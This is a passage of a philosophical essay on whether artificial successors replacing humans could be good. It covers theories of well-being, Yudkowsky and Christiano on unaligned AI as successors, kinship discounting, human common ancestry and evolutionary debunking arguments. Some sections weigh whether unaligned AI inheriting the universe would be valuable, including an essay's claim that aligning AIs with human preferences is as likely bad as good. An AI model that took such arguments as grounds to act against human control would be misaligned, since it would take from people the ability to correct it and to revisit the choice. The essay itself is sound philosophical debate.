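Vox's article objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to us. "Value to someone" could mean that whatever is good must be good for someone, which Faggella can accept because his successors' bliss would be good for them. Or it could mean that things matter only because someone cares about them, in which case the objection comes back to Williams's appeal to loyalty to our own side. A comment on the 2026 essay *Alignment and Succession* argues that once we say what determines value, we have to accept that replacing humans might be best. This is true if value depends entirely on qualities that others could have, but not if some of it depends on a thing's history, as with an original painting.

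### Which goods count, and for whom

The impartial view neither favours nor disfavours artificial minds as such. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came into existence should affect their moral status. Whether a particular successor would be an improvement depends first on what makes a life good.

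| The successor's life | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats one blissful experience for ever | Excellent | Good, if it wants nothing else | Poor |
| Feels nothing and wants only that fourteen stars exist | Worthless | Good | Poor |
| Feels nothing but makes real discoveries | Worthless | Good, if it wants to make them | Perhaps of some value |
| Is long and happy, with friends and projects | Good | Good | Excellent |

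These verdicts apply to simple versions of each theory. Some desire theorists would not count a wish about the number of stars, and some objective list theorists think that nothing is good for a being that can't enjoy it.

The differences matter because the most efficient way to produce a good depends on what the good is. Bostrom and Shulman think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, a hedonist with a galaxy's resources should find the experience that gives the most pleasure for its energy and repeat it as often as possible. Someone who accepts an objective list theory would find the result dreadful. That person might still prefer artificial successors to human ones, since artificial minds might also be better at friendship and discovery, but these minds would be quite different from the hedonist's and would probably need more resources.

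For hedonists, the comparison also depends on whether the minds are conscious. Suppose the minds in Future C have a 40 per cent chance of being conscious, and their lives are worth nothing if they are not. Their expected welfare level is then 40, lower than the 50 in A. But if the energy that supports one life in A supports 120 in C, C has more total expected welfare even if the chance is one per cent. Longtermists who act on a chance of one in a billion can't easily dismiss a chance of one per cent, though they can insist on finding out more before anyone dies out.

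Some philosophers deny that consciousness is necessary for moral status. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's idea that a citizen is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth pursuing in life. They argue that a machine with no feelings could have both capacities, and would then be a person with claims on the rest of us. They do not think current systems qualify, or that future ones will by accident.

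Even if they are right, it follows only that we would owe unfeeling persons fair treatment if we made them, not that a galaxy of them would be a good future. An impartialist who thinks that welfare requires feeling could respect all their rights and still think that everything that mattered would be lost if they replaced us.

### Whether an undirected successor would pursue anything good

Shiller assumes we will choose what our successors are like. The prospects differ if they choose for themselves, or if we try to shape them and fail. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human values would contain "almost nothing of worth".

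Yudkowsky argues that a good future needs several values together. A mind that had nearly all our values but lacked boredom might replay a single ideal experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery but not actual discoveries would shut itself in something like an experience machine. A mind that valued discoveries but not experience might fill the universe with science that nobody enjoyed. Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks it will come about only if something that values it is in control.

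The argument relies heavily on an objective list of goods, since a hedonist would not object to the endlessly repeated experience if it was blissful enough. Most people who find the example persuasive probably think variety and contact with reality matter too.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that competition would preserve boredom. Spiders and sea urchins seem to tolerate endless monotony, but parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. The animals that get bored tend to live longer and cope with changing surroundings, so they have to keep learning. Minds competing in a changing world would also have to keep learning. This is a reasonable argument that curiosity would survive, though an efficient mind might explore only as much as it needed to. The argument gives less reason to expect the other goods to survive, since Bostrom worried that competition would remove art and perhaps consciousness.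 Bostrom and Shulman likewise warn that unregulated evolution among digital minds may not lead to good outcomes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a more hopeful view in "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" (2018). He asked which AIs would be "good successors". An AI qualifies if we should prefer handing it the universe to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what we want. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value that we would lose by building them. But he was very unsure, and thought that more reflection could lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent.

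Christiano shares Yudkowsky's suspicion of optimists who compare AI to a child. He thinks comparing it to a company would be just as accurate. We might like the thought of our mechanical children spreading through the galaxy and making their own kind of art, but we might equally get an automated PepsiCo doing the same to maximise its own kind of profit. He also warns against confusing an AI whose welfare matters with an AI whose choices we should welcome, since a conscious machine could deserve kindness and still want to fill the universe with something worthless.

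Christiano's best candidate for a good successor is a civilisation that evolved in a computer simulation of a planet like ours. Its members would have no biological tie to us and might never have heard of us. But he doubts that the goodness of a civilisation depends on very detailed facts about its origins. For example, its people's lives would hardly be less valuable if their planet had been 10 per cent smaller than Earth. He would hope to select civilisations that would show other civilisations the same generosity.

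Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky thinks that human ancestry is what makes a future good. In another essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if aliens had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, we might want to be their friends. He thinks inheritance from humans matters because human values are the only ones known to be reliably directed at the goods he cares about. Christiano thinks evolution might produce values close enough to them a second time. A person who cares only about goods can therefore have a strong practical reason to keep humans in charge, though that reason would disappear if the successors proved trustworthy.

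*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* challenges even this practical reason. Developers train AIs largely on human data, so unaligned AIs will probably pick up many human concepts of what is valuable and are unlikely to want anything as arbitrary as paperclips. They may also be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. And if AIs enjoyed making paperclips, their satisfaction would count, just as a person's enjoyment of a luxury watch does.

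The essay adds that humans are not very good utilitarians. Few of us have a strong wish to fill the universe with happy beings, and most of the conscious creatures we deliberately create are animals we mean to eat. AIs that did what we wanted might therefore use the galaxy for our comfort and produce little happiness in anyone else. The essay concludes that, from a total utilitarian perspective, it is about equally plausible that making AIs share our preferences would be good or bad.

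This is a fair criticism of people who assume that human control would maximise welfare, but it treats human preferences as fixed. Christiano wants AI that does what we ask mainly because it would let us keep thinking, and hand over the galaxy later if that turned out to be best. Handing it over now would rule out changing our minds. The octopus is better evidence that consciousness evolves in animals than that it will arise in machines, which need not face an animal's problems of staying alive.

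Shaping successors to want good things may also conflict with treating them well, a difficulty Bradley and Saad raise. An impartialist can't ignore it, because the AIs' interests would count as much as ours as soon as they had any.

### People as containers

Many critics think the impartial view involves the wrong attitude to people. If what matters is the amount of good in the world, people seem to matter only as containers for it. The philosopher Tom Regan compared this to caring about what is in a cup but not about the cup itself. We may be glad to replace a cup with one that holds more, but parents who lose a child do not feel that a happier baby would make up for the loss.

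Impartialists can reply that this gets the order of explanation backwards, because we want people to be happy on the grounds that they matter and happiness is good for them. In "Value Receptacles" (2015), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare separately, without treating people as interchangeable. You have nothing to regret when you swap one banknote for another of the same value, but if you can save only one of two drowning strangers, you should regret the other's death even if you chose correctly. A utilitarian can feel that regret and can think that a loss remains even when a greater good outweighs it.

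This answer works well for people who exist, but it is less helpful for those who might never exist, because there is nobody yet for whose sake we would create them. Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that, strictly applied, this view would leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for the benefit of future generations. Impartialists can also point out that it would be wrong to create a mind that would only suffer, even though there is nobody yet for whose sake we would refrain. If the misery of possible people counts against creating them, it isn't obvious why their happiness shouldn't count in favour. Bennett and others accept this asymmetry, but they need to explain it.

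The objection does less damage to Shiller than to the longtermists. He needs only the claim that if somebody is going to live here after us, it should be somebody who lives well, and he would let everyone now alive live out their lives. The longtermist argument also requires that each extra happy life makes the world better, even if the alternative is that nobody lives it. A simple utilitarian who let living humans starve to feed super-beneficiaries might sincerely regret each death, but the humans could still complain that they had lost their food because they were less efficient at turning it into happiness.

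## How far partiality to kin reaches into the future

People who put their own family first may hope that the longtermist argument doesn't apply to them. A mother cares more about her daughter than about strangers, and perhaps a little less about her grandchildren than about her daughter. If her concern keeps shrinking with each generation, she might hardly care about people a thousand years from now, even her own descendants.

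### Pure time preference in the Ramsey formula

Economists have a formula with room for this kind of shrinking concern. A government that builds a sea wall or cuts carbon emissions gives up some consumption now for the sake of benefits later. The social discount rate is the lowest yearly return that makes such an exchange worthwhile. Economists usually calculate it with a formula that goes back to the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published a theory of saving in 1928:

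*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the social discount rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. So η*g* accounts for later people probably being richer and getting less from each extra dollar. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), reduces the weight of later people's *well-being*, even if they are no richer than we are.

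Small differences in δ have large effects over long periods. According to *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy*, the default values in RICE, an economic model of climate change, are 1.5 for η and 1.5 per cent a year for δ. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, *r* is then 4.5 per cent, and it is worth spending only about $150 today to prevent a million dollars of damage in 200 years. The economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed climate change for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1 per cent, which raises the $150 to about $2,230 if the other numbers stay the same. Stern's 0.1 per cent represented the yearly risk that humanity would die out before it could enjoy the benefits, rather than a preference for the present.

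Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but Beard and Kaczmarek suspect in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he was less sure than this sounds. Ramsey wrote elsewhere that his picture of the world was "drawn in perspective and not like a model to scale", and that he applied the perspective to time as well as space.

Most moral philosophers have sided with the first remark. But Stern thought one ethical argument for a positive δ had "some traction", namely that we have closer ties to the generations nearest to us. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen took up this argument in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, a 2019 working paper that he published in 2022. He uses "discounting for kinship" to mean giving later generations less weight because they are less closely related to us.

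Critics of pure time preference often say that a person's date of birth cannot lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that discounting need not assume that it does. His reason for caring more about his wife than about anyone else is agent-relative, and we could have reasons of that kind to favour our children's generation. He uses "kinship" broadly, for whatever makes family ties matter, whether that is upbringing or blood.

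### Parfit's objections and Mogensen's replies

Parfit had discussed the idea in less than a page of *Reasons and Persons*. He denied that it could justify economists' discount rates, partly because economists apply them to every kind of effect, including grave harms. Parfit thought that special relationships make no difference to whether we may inflict a grave harm on someone.

Mogensen has two replies. The first is that later people may owe their existence to a bad climate policy, as in Shiller's argument, so it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. The second, to which Mogensen gives more weight, is that relationships do matter when we inflict harm. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think you may turn it. If the one is your own child, you have a much stronger reason not to, and the philosopher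 Frances Kamm thinks turning it would be wrong.

The trolley case shows that Parfit's claim was too broad, but it does little to support discounting. Your tie to your child gives her extra protection against being harmed by you without reducing the stranger's protection. Whoever left the broken glass in Parfit's wood could not excuse themselves by saying they were unrelated to the child.

Parfit also objected that economists keep δ constant, so that the weight of later people shrinks towards zero. Kinship cannot work like that, because a family tie gives us a reason to care about someone on top of whatever we owe to any human being. That extra reason can weaken to nothing, but what we owe to a stranger will remain. So no descendant of ours should count for less than a stranger who is alive today, and δ has to fall towards zero as we look further ahead.

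Mogensen accepts this conclusion and argues that δ need not be constant. Economists like a constant rate because it keeps plans consistent. With a falling rate, we might care almost equally about the tenth and eleventh generations from now and leave money in trust for the eleventh. But the ninth generation will care much more about the tenth, their own children, than about the eleventh, and may want to break the trust. Mogensen replies that inconsistency is a fault only within a single outlook. If one person believes something and another denies it, neither is inconsistent. Likewise, the ninth generation will be different people from us, with different children. This seems right, since we don't call a family irrational when a father puts his daughter first and she later puts her own daughter first.

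### A floor under the discount

Since no descendant may count for less than a living stranger, we can test a proposed discount by asking how we would treat strangers now. The 2019 working paper applies this test to a discount rate, δ, of 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, one person now counts for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now, or about three million living 1,000 years from now. Anyone who accepts the 500-year figure for their own descendants must also be willing to count one of their own people for as much as 1,710 strangers alive today. This seems to Mogensen "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that, leaving aside the risk that future people will not exist, their weight should never fall below about 1/500 of our own.

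Invented numbers can illustrate how such a floor works. Suppose you give a stranger a weight of 1, and a descendant *n* generations away a weight of 1 + 998 × 2⁻ⁿ. The 1 is what you owe anybody, and the rest is the extra for kinship, which halves with each generation, like the share of your DNA that a descendant inherits. The last column assumes that a generation lasts 30 years.

| Descendant | Weight | Yearly rate at which the weight is falling |
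|---|---|---|
| Child | 500 | 2.3% |
| Grandchild | 250.5 | 2.3% |
| Tenth generation | 1.97 | 0.9% |
| Twentieth generation | 1.001 | 0.002% |

For two generations, partiality to kin declines much as if an economist had applied a rather high discount rate. By the twentieth generation, about 600 years away, almost none of it is left, and your descendants count as strangers do.

The total concern you owe your descendants does not shrink from one generation to the next. If everyone has two children and the family lines stay separate, the number of your descendants doubles with each generation while the extra weight each one gets for being your kin halves, so the extra weights add up to 998 in each generation. The basic weights add up to 2 for your children, 1,024 for the tenth generation and more than a million for the twentieth. From the tenth generation onwards, most of the concern you owe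 your descendants is concern you would owe any group of that size.

The same weights apply to the choice between Futures A and C, where A is better only if our descendants count for more than twice as much as strangers. They do through the ninth generation, but the weight falls to 1.97 in the tenth. So family partiality of this strength would favour A for less than three centuries and C after that, if we have the same reason to create good lives for strangers as for kin.

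A weight of 1/500 does not block the longtermist argument either. The 10²⁴ future people in that argument would count for as much as 2 × 10²¹ of us, and a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them would equal affecting two trillion of us, about 250 times the number of people now alive.

Riedener's main objection to kinship discounting is that we are never less closely related to a descendant than to an unrelated contemporary, and we plainly ought to care a good deal about unrelated contemporaries. To answer the reply that all humans are distant cousins, he imagines that half of humanity descends from aliens who looked just like us and arrived long ago. We would still owe those neighbours considerable concern, and helping a quadrillion of them would matter more than almost anything else we could do. He thinks gratitude, compensation and friendship also fail to justify discounting, because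 each gives us reason to do more for some people than for strangers, but no reason to do less for anyone.

The objection is convincing if we have strong reasons to create happy people. Without that assumption, it is much weaker, because our duties to living strangers need not extend to possible people. A parent who wants to resist the longtermist argument would do better to question whether we have such reasons than to rely on family ties.

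Economists often defend pure time preference by saying that without it, we would have to make absurd sacrifices. Kenneth Arrow, for example, calculated that with δ at zero, the present generation might have to save at least two thirds of its income. A constant rate of 1.5 per cent avoids this because it gives benefits in the distant future almost no weight. Discounting for kinship does not avoid it, at least not by itself, and Mogensen does not try to use it that way. He thinks we should be open to the possibility that morality does require very great sacrifices.

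Much of the partiality is also optional. Most people think a parent may buy their child an expensive present even when a cheap one would have made the child reasonably happy and the difference could have gone to children in extreme poverty. In effect, the parent weights their own child's welfare at hundreds or thousands of times that of a stranger's child, but few people think the parent must do this. Mogensen concludes that morality requires some partiality to close relatives but permits much more. You would then be allowed to give your own child a weight of 500, but you would do nothing wrong if you chose to give much more to posterity.

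### Partiality as a whole generation

Discounting for kinship has awkward consequences for climate policy. A Norwegian with no family in Bangladesh is related to neither present nor future Bangladeshis, so kinship gives no reason to favour helping poor Bangladeshis now over protecting later ones from floods. A government also has no single δ to use, because each of us has different descendants.

Mogensen suggests that these problems disappear if we ask what everyone now alive should do together. He calls this global collectivism and introduces it with a rescue case. Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and Zoya, a stranger to both families, are drowning. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save exactly two people. It seems clear that they should save Kasei and Nikki. Yet Hiroko by herself has no reason to prefer saving Kasei and Nikki to saving Kasei and Zoya,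 because Nikki and Zoya are both strangers to her. Nadezhda likewise has no reason to prefer saving Nikki and Kasei to saving Nikki and Zoya. So the mothers together have a reason, which neither has alone, to save that particular pair.

In the same way, Mogensen says, the next generation are *our* children, whoever their individual parents are, and each later generation is more distantly related to us. No human being who will ever live is a stranger to the world community as a whole. Governments that set climate policy together could therefore use one discount rate for everyone, though it would have to decline over time.

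Mogensen, crediting the philosopher Alex Dietz, argues that the floor on our concern for our descendants remains even if our community includes everyone, leaving no living strangers to compare them with. If we had discovered human beings on another planet, we would have owed them something. Their absence is only an accident, and that can hardly permit us to care less about our descendants.

The invented weights show a more basic difficulty with global collectivism. Suppose that a generation's reasons are simply the sum of its members' reasons. A child receives an extra weight of 499 from each of two parents, or 998 in total. A person in the tenth generation receives an extra weight of less than 1 from each ancestor now alive, but has 1,024 places for such ancestors in the family tree, so the total is again 998. If partiality halves with each generation, then, the present generation as a whole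 has just as much reason to care about the tenth as about the first. A discount would require partiality to fall by more than half each time, or a different account of how a group's reasons depend on those of its members.

Mogensen knows that he has not provided such an account. He points out that reasons cannot simply pass from parents to the group, because Kasei's mother is Hiroko, not a group. He also leaves open whether "the world community" consists of people or states, and whether its members must do what the group has most reason to do. The rescue is persuasive partly because each mother gets her own child back, whereas a world community deciding about people in 3026 cannot offer anyone a comparable arrangement.

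### Lloyd's discount for strangers

A relationship could undermine the longtermist argument only if it connected us even to living strangers and weakened for people further in the future. The philosopher Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, thinks closeness in time is such a relationship. In his example, someone who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town in seventy years, when it will have 6,000 people. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would save the 5,000. He defends the view that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives, and sometimes requires us to save the smaller number.

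He also cites a 2003 survey by the psychologist Shane Frederick. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324. But 64 per cent of his respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one a hundred years from now were equally bad. Lloyd answers that people can think two deaths equally bad and still think we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one.

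This evidence is rather weak. People may favour the 5,000 because they suspect that someone will find another way to stop the second missile within seventy years. As Frederick himself warned, asking people to compare lives now with lives later may suggest that later lives should count for less. Even if we take the bunker case at face value, preferring 5,000 people to 6,000 shows only that a life seventy years away counts for less than five sixths of a life now.

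Lloyd explains why nearness in time should matter by appealing to the events each of us can still influence. None of us can have a duty to prevent the Second World War, because it is too late. The woman in the bunker and the people the first missile threatens in five days can influence nearly all the same events. But by the time the second missile fires, seventy years of events will be beyond anybody's influence. Lloyd thinks people who share responsibility for a stretch of history have a tie somewhat like that between friends or fellow citizens.

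It is not obvious that this tie matters much. Lloyd admits that he cannot yet define how far two people's responsibilities overlap. The tie also holds only between moral agents (beings who have duties), so a newborn baby in the nearer town would get no extra weight from it, though most people who want to save that town presumably want to save its babies too. Like membership of de-Shalit's communities, the tie does not depend on ancestry, so it would favour an artificial mind that had duties and lived among us now over our descendants in 3026.

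Lloyd agrees that the weight we give to future people must stop falling at some point. If it fell to zero, there would be a date so remote that we should save one person today rather than a billion people then, which he finds extremely implausible. We have a general duty to save anyone, and nearness in time only adds to it. But he can set this minimum weight lower than Mogensen can, because on his view even a stranger on the other side of the world has a tie to us that people in the far future lack.

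He illustrates this with a donor who has $3,500, which by one estimate would save about one life if given to the Against Malaria Foundation. By the most favourable estimate he cites, reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs ten cents for each year of life. At seventy years a life, $3,500 would add 500 future lives in expectation. So if far-future people count for clearly less than 1/500 as much as people now, the donor should give to the malaria charity. The same source's least favourable estimate is $100 for each year of life. The $3,500 would then add only half a life in expectation, and the malaria charity would be the better choice even if future people counted as much as people now.

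Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that we could have a stronger duty to save one person tomorrow than to save 500 people in a million years. But 1/500 is far below five sixths, and the bunker gives us no reason to go that far. Many longtermists would also use numbers much larger than 500, and a floor slightly below 1/500 would then make little difference. Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a time preference partly on grounds like Lloyd's, conclude that it probably doesn't weaken the case for preventing human extinction.

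### The merging of family lines

The distinction we have drawn so far between your descendants and strangers' descendants disappears over a few thousand years. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and 33 generations back, a family tree has more than eight billion places. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must fill many places, and the family trees of people who seem unrelated must overlap.

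*Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans* (Rohde, Olson and Chang, 2004) estimates that the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today lived only a few thousand years ago, even allowing for people's tendency to have children with others from their own region and social group. Scientific American's *Humans Are All More Closely Related Than We Commonly Think* dates this ancestor to between 1400 BC and AD 55. If we go back somewhat further, to a point between about 5300 and 2200 BC, all of us have exactly the same ancestors. The science writer Steve Olson explains in *Research on Ancestry* that people from that time are either ancestors of everyone living today or ancestors of no one living today.

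The same reasoning applies to the future. Language Log quotes a theorem that Joseph Chang proved in 1999 for a population in which people choose partners at random. In a large population of *n* people, after about 1.77 × log₂ *n* generations, everyone who still has descendants is very likely to be an ancestor of the whole population. For eight billion people, that is 58 generations, or about 1,750 years. Real people do not choose partners at random, so the process will take longer, probably some thousands of years if the past is a guide. After that, your family line will either have died out or include every living human.

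In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the anthropologist John Hawks says he thinks newer evidence supports the 2004 result. DNA from ancient and living people shows a great deal of movement between continents in the last few thousand years, and he thinks the migration rates in the models are probably too low. The best candidate for an exception is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off about 12,000 years ago. There is no evidence that anyone crossed the strait again until European ships arrived in the 1600s. All the remaining descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians now also have ancestors from elsewhere, as a result of colonisation, disease and murder.

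A person can descend from someone without inheriting any of their DNA. *Genes and queens* uses William the Conqueror as an example. The DNA inherited from an ancestor halves on average with each generation, so if he lived 33 generations ago, a descendant should expect less than one of the 3.2 billion letters in their genome to come from him by a single line of descent. According to Scientific American, people carry genes from fewer than half of their ancestors 11 generations back. The same must hold in the other direction, so a typical descendant of yours in about 330 years will probably have no DNA from you.

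Once the lines merge, later people will descend from you by many routes, and your share in each of them will stop shrinking. In a steady population of eight billion, that share will average about one eight-billionth. With the invented weights, this would raise your descendants' weight from 1 to about 1.0000001.

No one's line can flourish at the expense of others in the far future, because by then each person alive today will be an ancestor of everyone or of no one. A man who left a fortune to his descendants in 9026 would have to divide it among the entire human race, or find that no descendants were left. If he cares about those descendants, he has the same reason to want clean air and peace for everyone. Counting adopted children and their families as kin would make everyone's descendants the same people sooner, because it would add links between family trees.

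The lines will merge only if people go on having children together. If settlers left for other stars in the next few centuries and never came back, their descendants might remain separate from ours permanently, far longer than the Tasmanians had been isolated by 1600. If they left after several thousand years of mixing, they would take everyone's ancestry with them. Genetic engineering could similarly divide humanity if some altered people could no longer have children with the rest. A present-day parent might then have descendants on only one side of the divide, and so have a reason based on kinship to favour that side.

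Artificial minds will probably never be our biological kin, because ancestry spreads only through having children. Someone who accepts cultural lineage, as Robin Hanson does, can count them as descendants, but partiality to biological kin gives us no reason to do so. It also gives us very little reason to prefer humans to machines in the far future, since an extra weight of 0.0000001 is far less than the doubling that Future A needs to beat Future C.

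A defender of lineage could say instead that descent does not come in degrees, so a descendant in 9026 is as much ours as a grandchild. This would favour all later humans over any machine. But parents don't usually feel this way about their thirtieth generation, and someone who does feels something more like loyalty to humanity than ordinary family affection. Even then, family ties only give us reasons to do more for our relatives. We would need some other argument to do less for a conscious machine than for a human stranger.

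## Whether an evolved preference for kin is evidence of what matters

People who want human heirs often mention evolution. Nina Panickssery calls her preference hardwired, which might seem to make it harder to dismiss. Some utilitarians cite evolution against the preference, because they think that once we know why we favour our kin, we should stop trusting the feeling.

### Why selection favours helping kin

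In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense. According to his rule, genes for helping tend to spread when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the relative gains, both measured in expected offspring. Relatedness, *r*, reflects how much more likely the two are to share a gene than random members of the population. It is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/8 for a first cousin and about zero for a stranger.

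Suppose a mother who gives away some of her food can expect 0.2 fewer future offspring, and whoever eats it can expect 0.6 more. If she feeds her child, *rb* is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so genes that dispose mothers to do this will spread. If she feeds a cousin, *rb* is only 0.075, and if she feeds a stranger, it is zero. Genes for feeding either of them will become rarer, unless the recipient returns the favour.

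The biologist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly said that he would not die to save his brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016) that saving two brothers or eight cousins would only make up for the loss of his own genes, so someone who wanted to spread his genes would have to die for three brothers or nine cousins.

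Mothers who fed their own children would leave more descendants than mothers who fed whichever child was hungriest, even if every child mattered equally or no child mattered at all. So we would expect parents to feel strongly that their own children come first, whether or not they are right.

The rule explains a parent's love better than it explains an interest in the people of 3026. Our ancestors could feed their children and grandchildren, but they had no way to single out their descendants thirty generations later for help, so there was little for selection to act on. Robin Hanson's claim that selection favours indulging our descendants is therefore much more plausible for the ones we meet than for later ones.

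### The argument against partiality

The best-known attempt to turn such explanations against partiality comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They wanted to solve a problem that had troubled Sidgwick. He thought it was rational to pursue one's own good, and also rational to follow universal benevolence, his version of the impartial view. These often conflict, and he could not see how to choose between them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue roughly as follows:

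1. If a belief comes from a process that has nothing to do with moral truth, the fact that it seems obvious does not justify it.
2. Evolution explains why we believe we should favour ourselves and our kin, and evolution has nothing to do with moral truth.
3. Evolution does not explain belief in universal benevolence, because anyone who acted on it would have spent time and food on strangers and left fewer descendants.
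4. A better explanation is that our ancestors evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems. Once people could reason, they could also discover truths that were no help to survival.
5. So the belief in universal benevolence keeps its justification, and the belief in partiality loses it.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It is meant to show that our strong feeling in favour of partiality is not evidence that partiality is right. Partiality could still be right even if the argument succeeds, since a belief with a bad source can be true.

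The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that some of our beliefs about relatives make no evolutionary sense. Most people think we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small benefit to a young, fertile one. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence also requires choosing the larger benefit, so the example supports their view. People may still favour the relative over a stranger who would benefit even more. But they learned their morals from parents and elders, who had an interest in teaching children to favour family.

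Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, doubts that impartiality is any more self-evident than partiality. Sidgwick thought it certainly not self-evident that we owe more to our own children than to others who depend on us equally. Crisp strongly suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, whose paper of the same title Crisp is discussing, cite leading thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, who they think converged on universal benevolence. Crisp answers that these traditions mostly base their principles on social roles or on returning favours, which is far from utilitarianism.

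Evolutionary debunking may also threaten the principle of universal benevolence. Cofnas (2020) devotes a chapter of an Oxford doctoral thesis to a possible debunking explanation of it. One could imagine, for example, that the principle spread because societies that taught kindness to strangers traded more and recruited more members. Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves describe their argument as persuasive but not decisive.

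The argument is strongest against partiality to close kin, but people who object to artificial heirs replacing human ones are mostly loyal to humanity as a whole. Singer and de Lazari-Radek would expect evolution to make us care about ourselves, our kin, people we cooperate with and members of groups of no more than about 200, but not about strangers outside the group. A wish that eight billion people should have human successors therefore looks about as useless for spreading one's genes as universal benevolence does. They could reply that this wish is ordinary group feeling that culture has extended to the whole species. But Crisp thinks we can see universal benevolence in much the same way, as an extension of the concern for others that evolution gave us.

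### Whether the belief that pleasure is good survives

Guy Kahane, who helped Pugh and Savulescu develop their defence of partiality to humanity, has a more damaging objection. In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), he grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains partiality but not universal benevolence. But universal benevolence requires only that we count everyone's good equally, and we can't act on it without some idea of what is good for people. Utilitarians usually say that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Kahane thinks these beliefs are among the easiest to explain by evolution, and he quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it relished the feeling of its bones breaking.

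So if an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that our children come first, it also seems to discredit the belief that suffering is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer said that if every theory of well-being has this problem, none has an advantage over the others. Kahane replies with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they learn that they admire him only because they were all brainwashed, they should not go back to discussing which of his qualities is best.

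A few ideas of the good life, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God, might escape this evolutionary objection, since celibacy does little to spread a person's genes. But a utilitarian who accepted one of these ideas would have to fill the galaxy with contemplatives and ignore whether they were in pain.

One possible reply to the argument is to assume that pain really is bad. Pain usually accompanies injury, so creatures that evolved to avoid injury would also have come to avoid something bad, and evolution would have led us to the truth by luck. Kahane does not say whether this reply is legitimate, but if it is, parents can likewise assume that they really do have special reason to care for their children, in which case evolution led them to the truth by luck too. He concludes that the argument undermines either both beliefs or neither.

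Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends the belief about pain in another way. On Kahane's account, injuries hurt, and evolution made us hate the pain. Bramble suggests that creatures may have hated pain from the beginning because it is bad and even simple creatures notice this. Injury may originally have been painless. Animals with a mutation that made injury painful would then have taken more care to avoid it and left more offspring. If so, evolution made use of our hatred of pain but did not produce it.

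Bramble admits that the hatred of pain and the link between pain and injury could have evolved together, in which case the debunking explanation would still work. He thinks this unlikely, because we could then have evolved to hate almost any feeling, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred. This is not very convincing, since a creature that evolved to hate a feeling might well be unable to imagine regarding it differently.

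Cases where the evolutionary purpose is missing don't separate the belief that pain is bad from the belief that my own child has special importance. Pain in a leg that a man has lost protects nothing but is no less bad, and a mother whose daughter is infertile loves her no less. A better reason for treating the beliefs differently is that the badness of pain seems to be part of how it feels, whereas my child's special importance depends on her being mine. Kahane replies that knowing what pain is like is not the same as knowing that it is objectively bad. Even if he is wrong, I can learn by introspection only that my own pain is bad for me, not that a stranger's pain matters equally.

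Bramble's defence also covers only pleasure and pain. Friendship, knowledge and achievement probably helped our ancestors too, and it is less obvious that their value is part of how they feel. Someone who accepted both the debunking argument and Bramble's reply might therefore be left with hedonism. That would be unwelcome to anyone who prefers Future C for its inhabitants' friendships and discoveries.

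Kahane advises utilitarians to defend impartiality on other grounds. Crisp, who once thought self-interest and universal benevolence about equally rational, has since moved towards impartiality for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He imagines visiting one planet where rational beings throw away value for no reason, and another where they are entirely unselfish and will sacrifice their own good for others. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. This seems right, but it shows only that complete unselfishness can be rational. Defenders of partiality can agree, since they need only claim that caring more about one's own can be rational too.

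### Offering a preference as a preference

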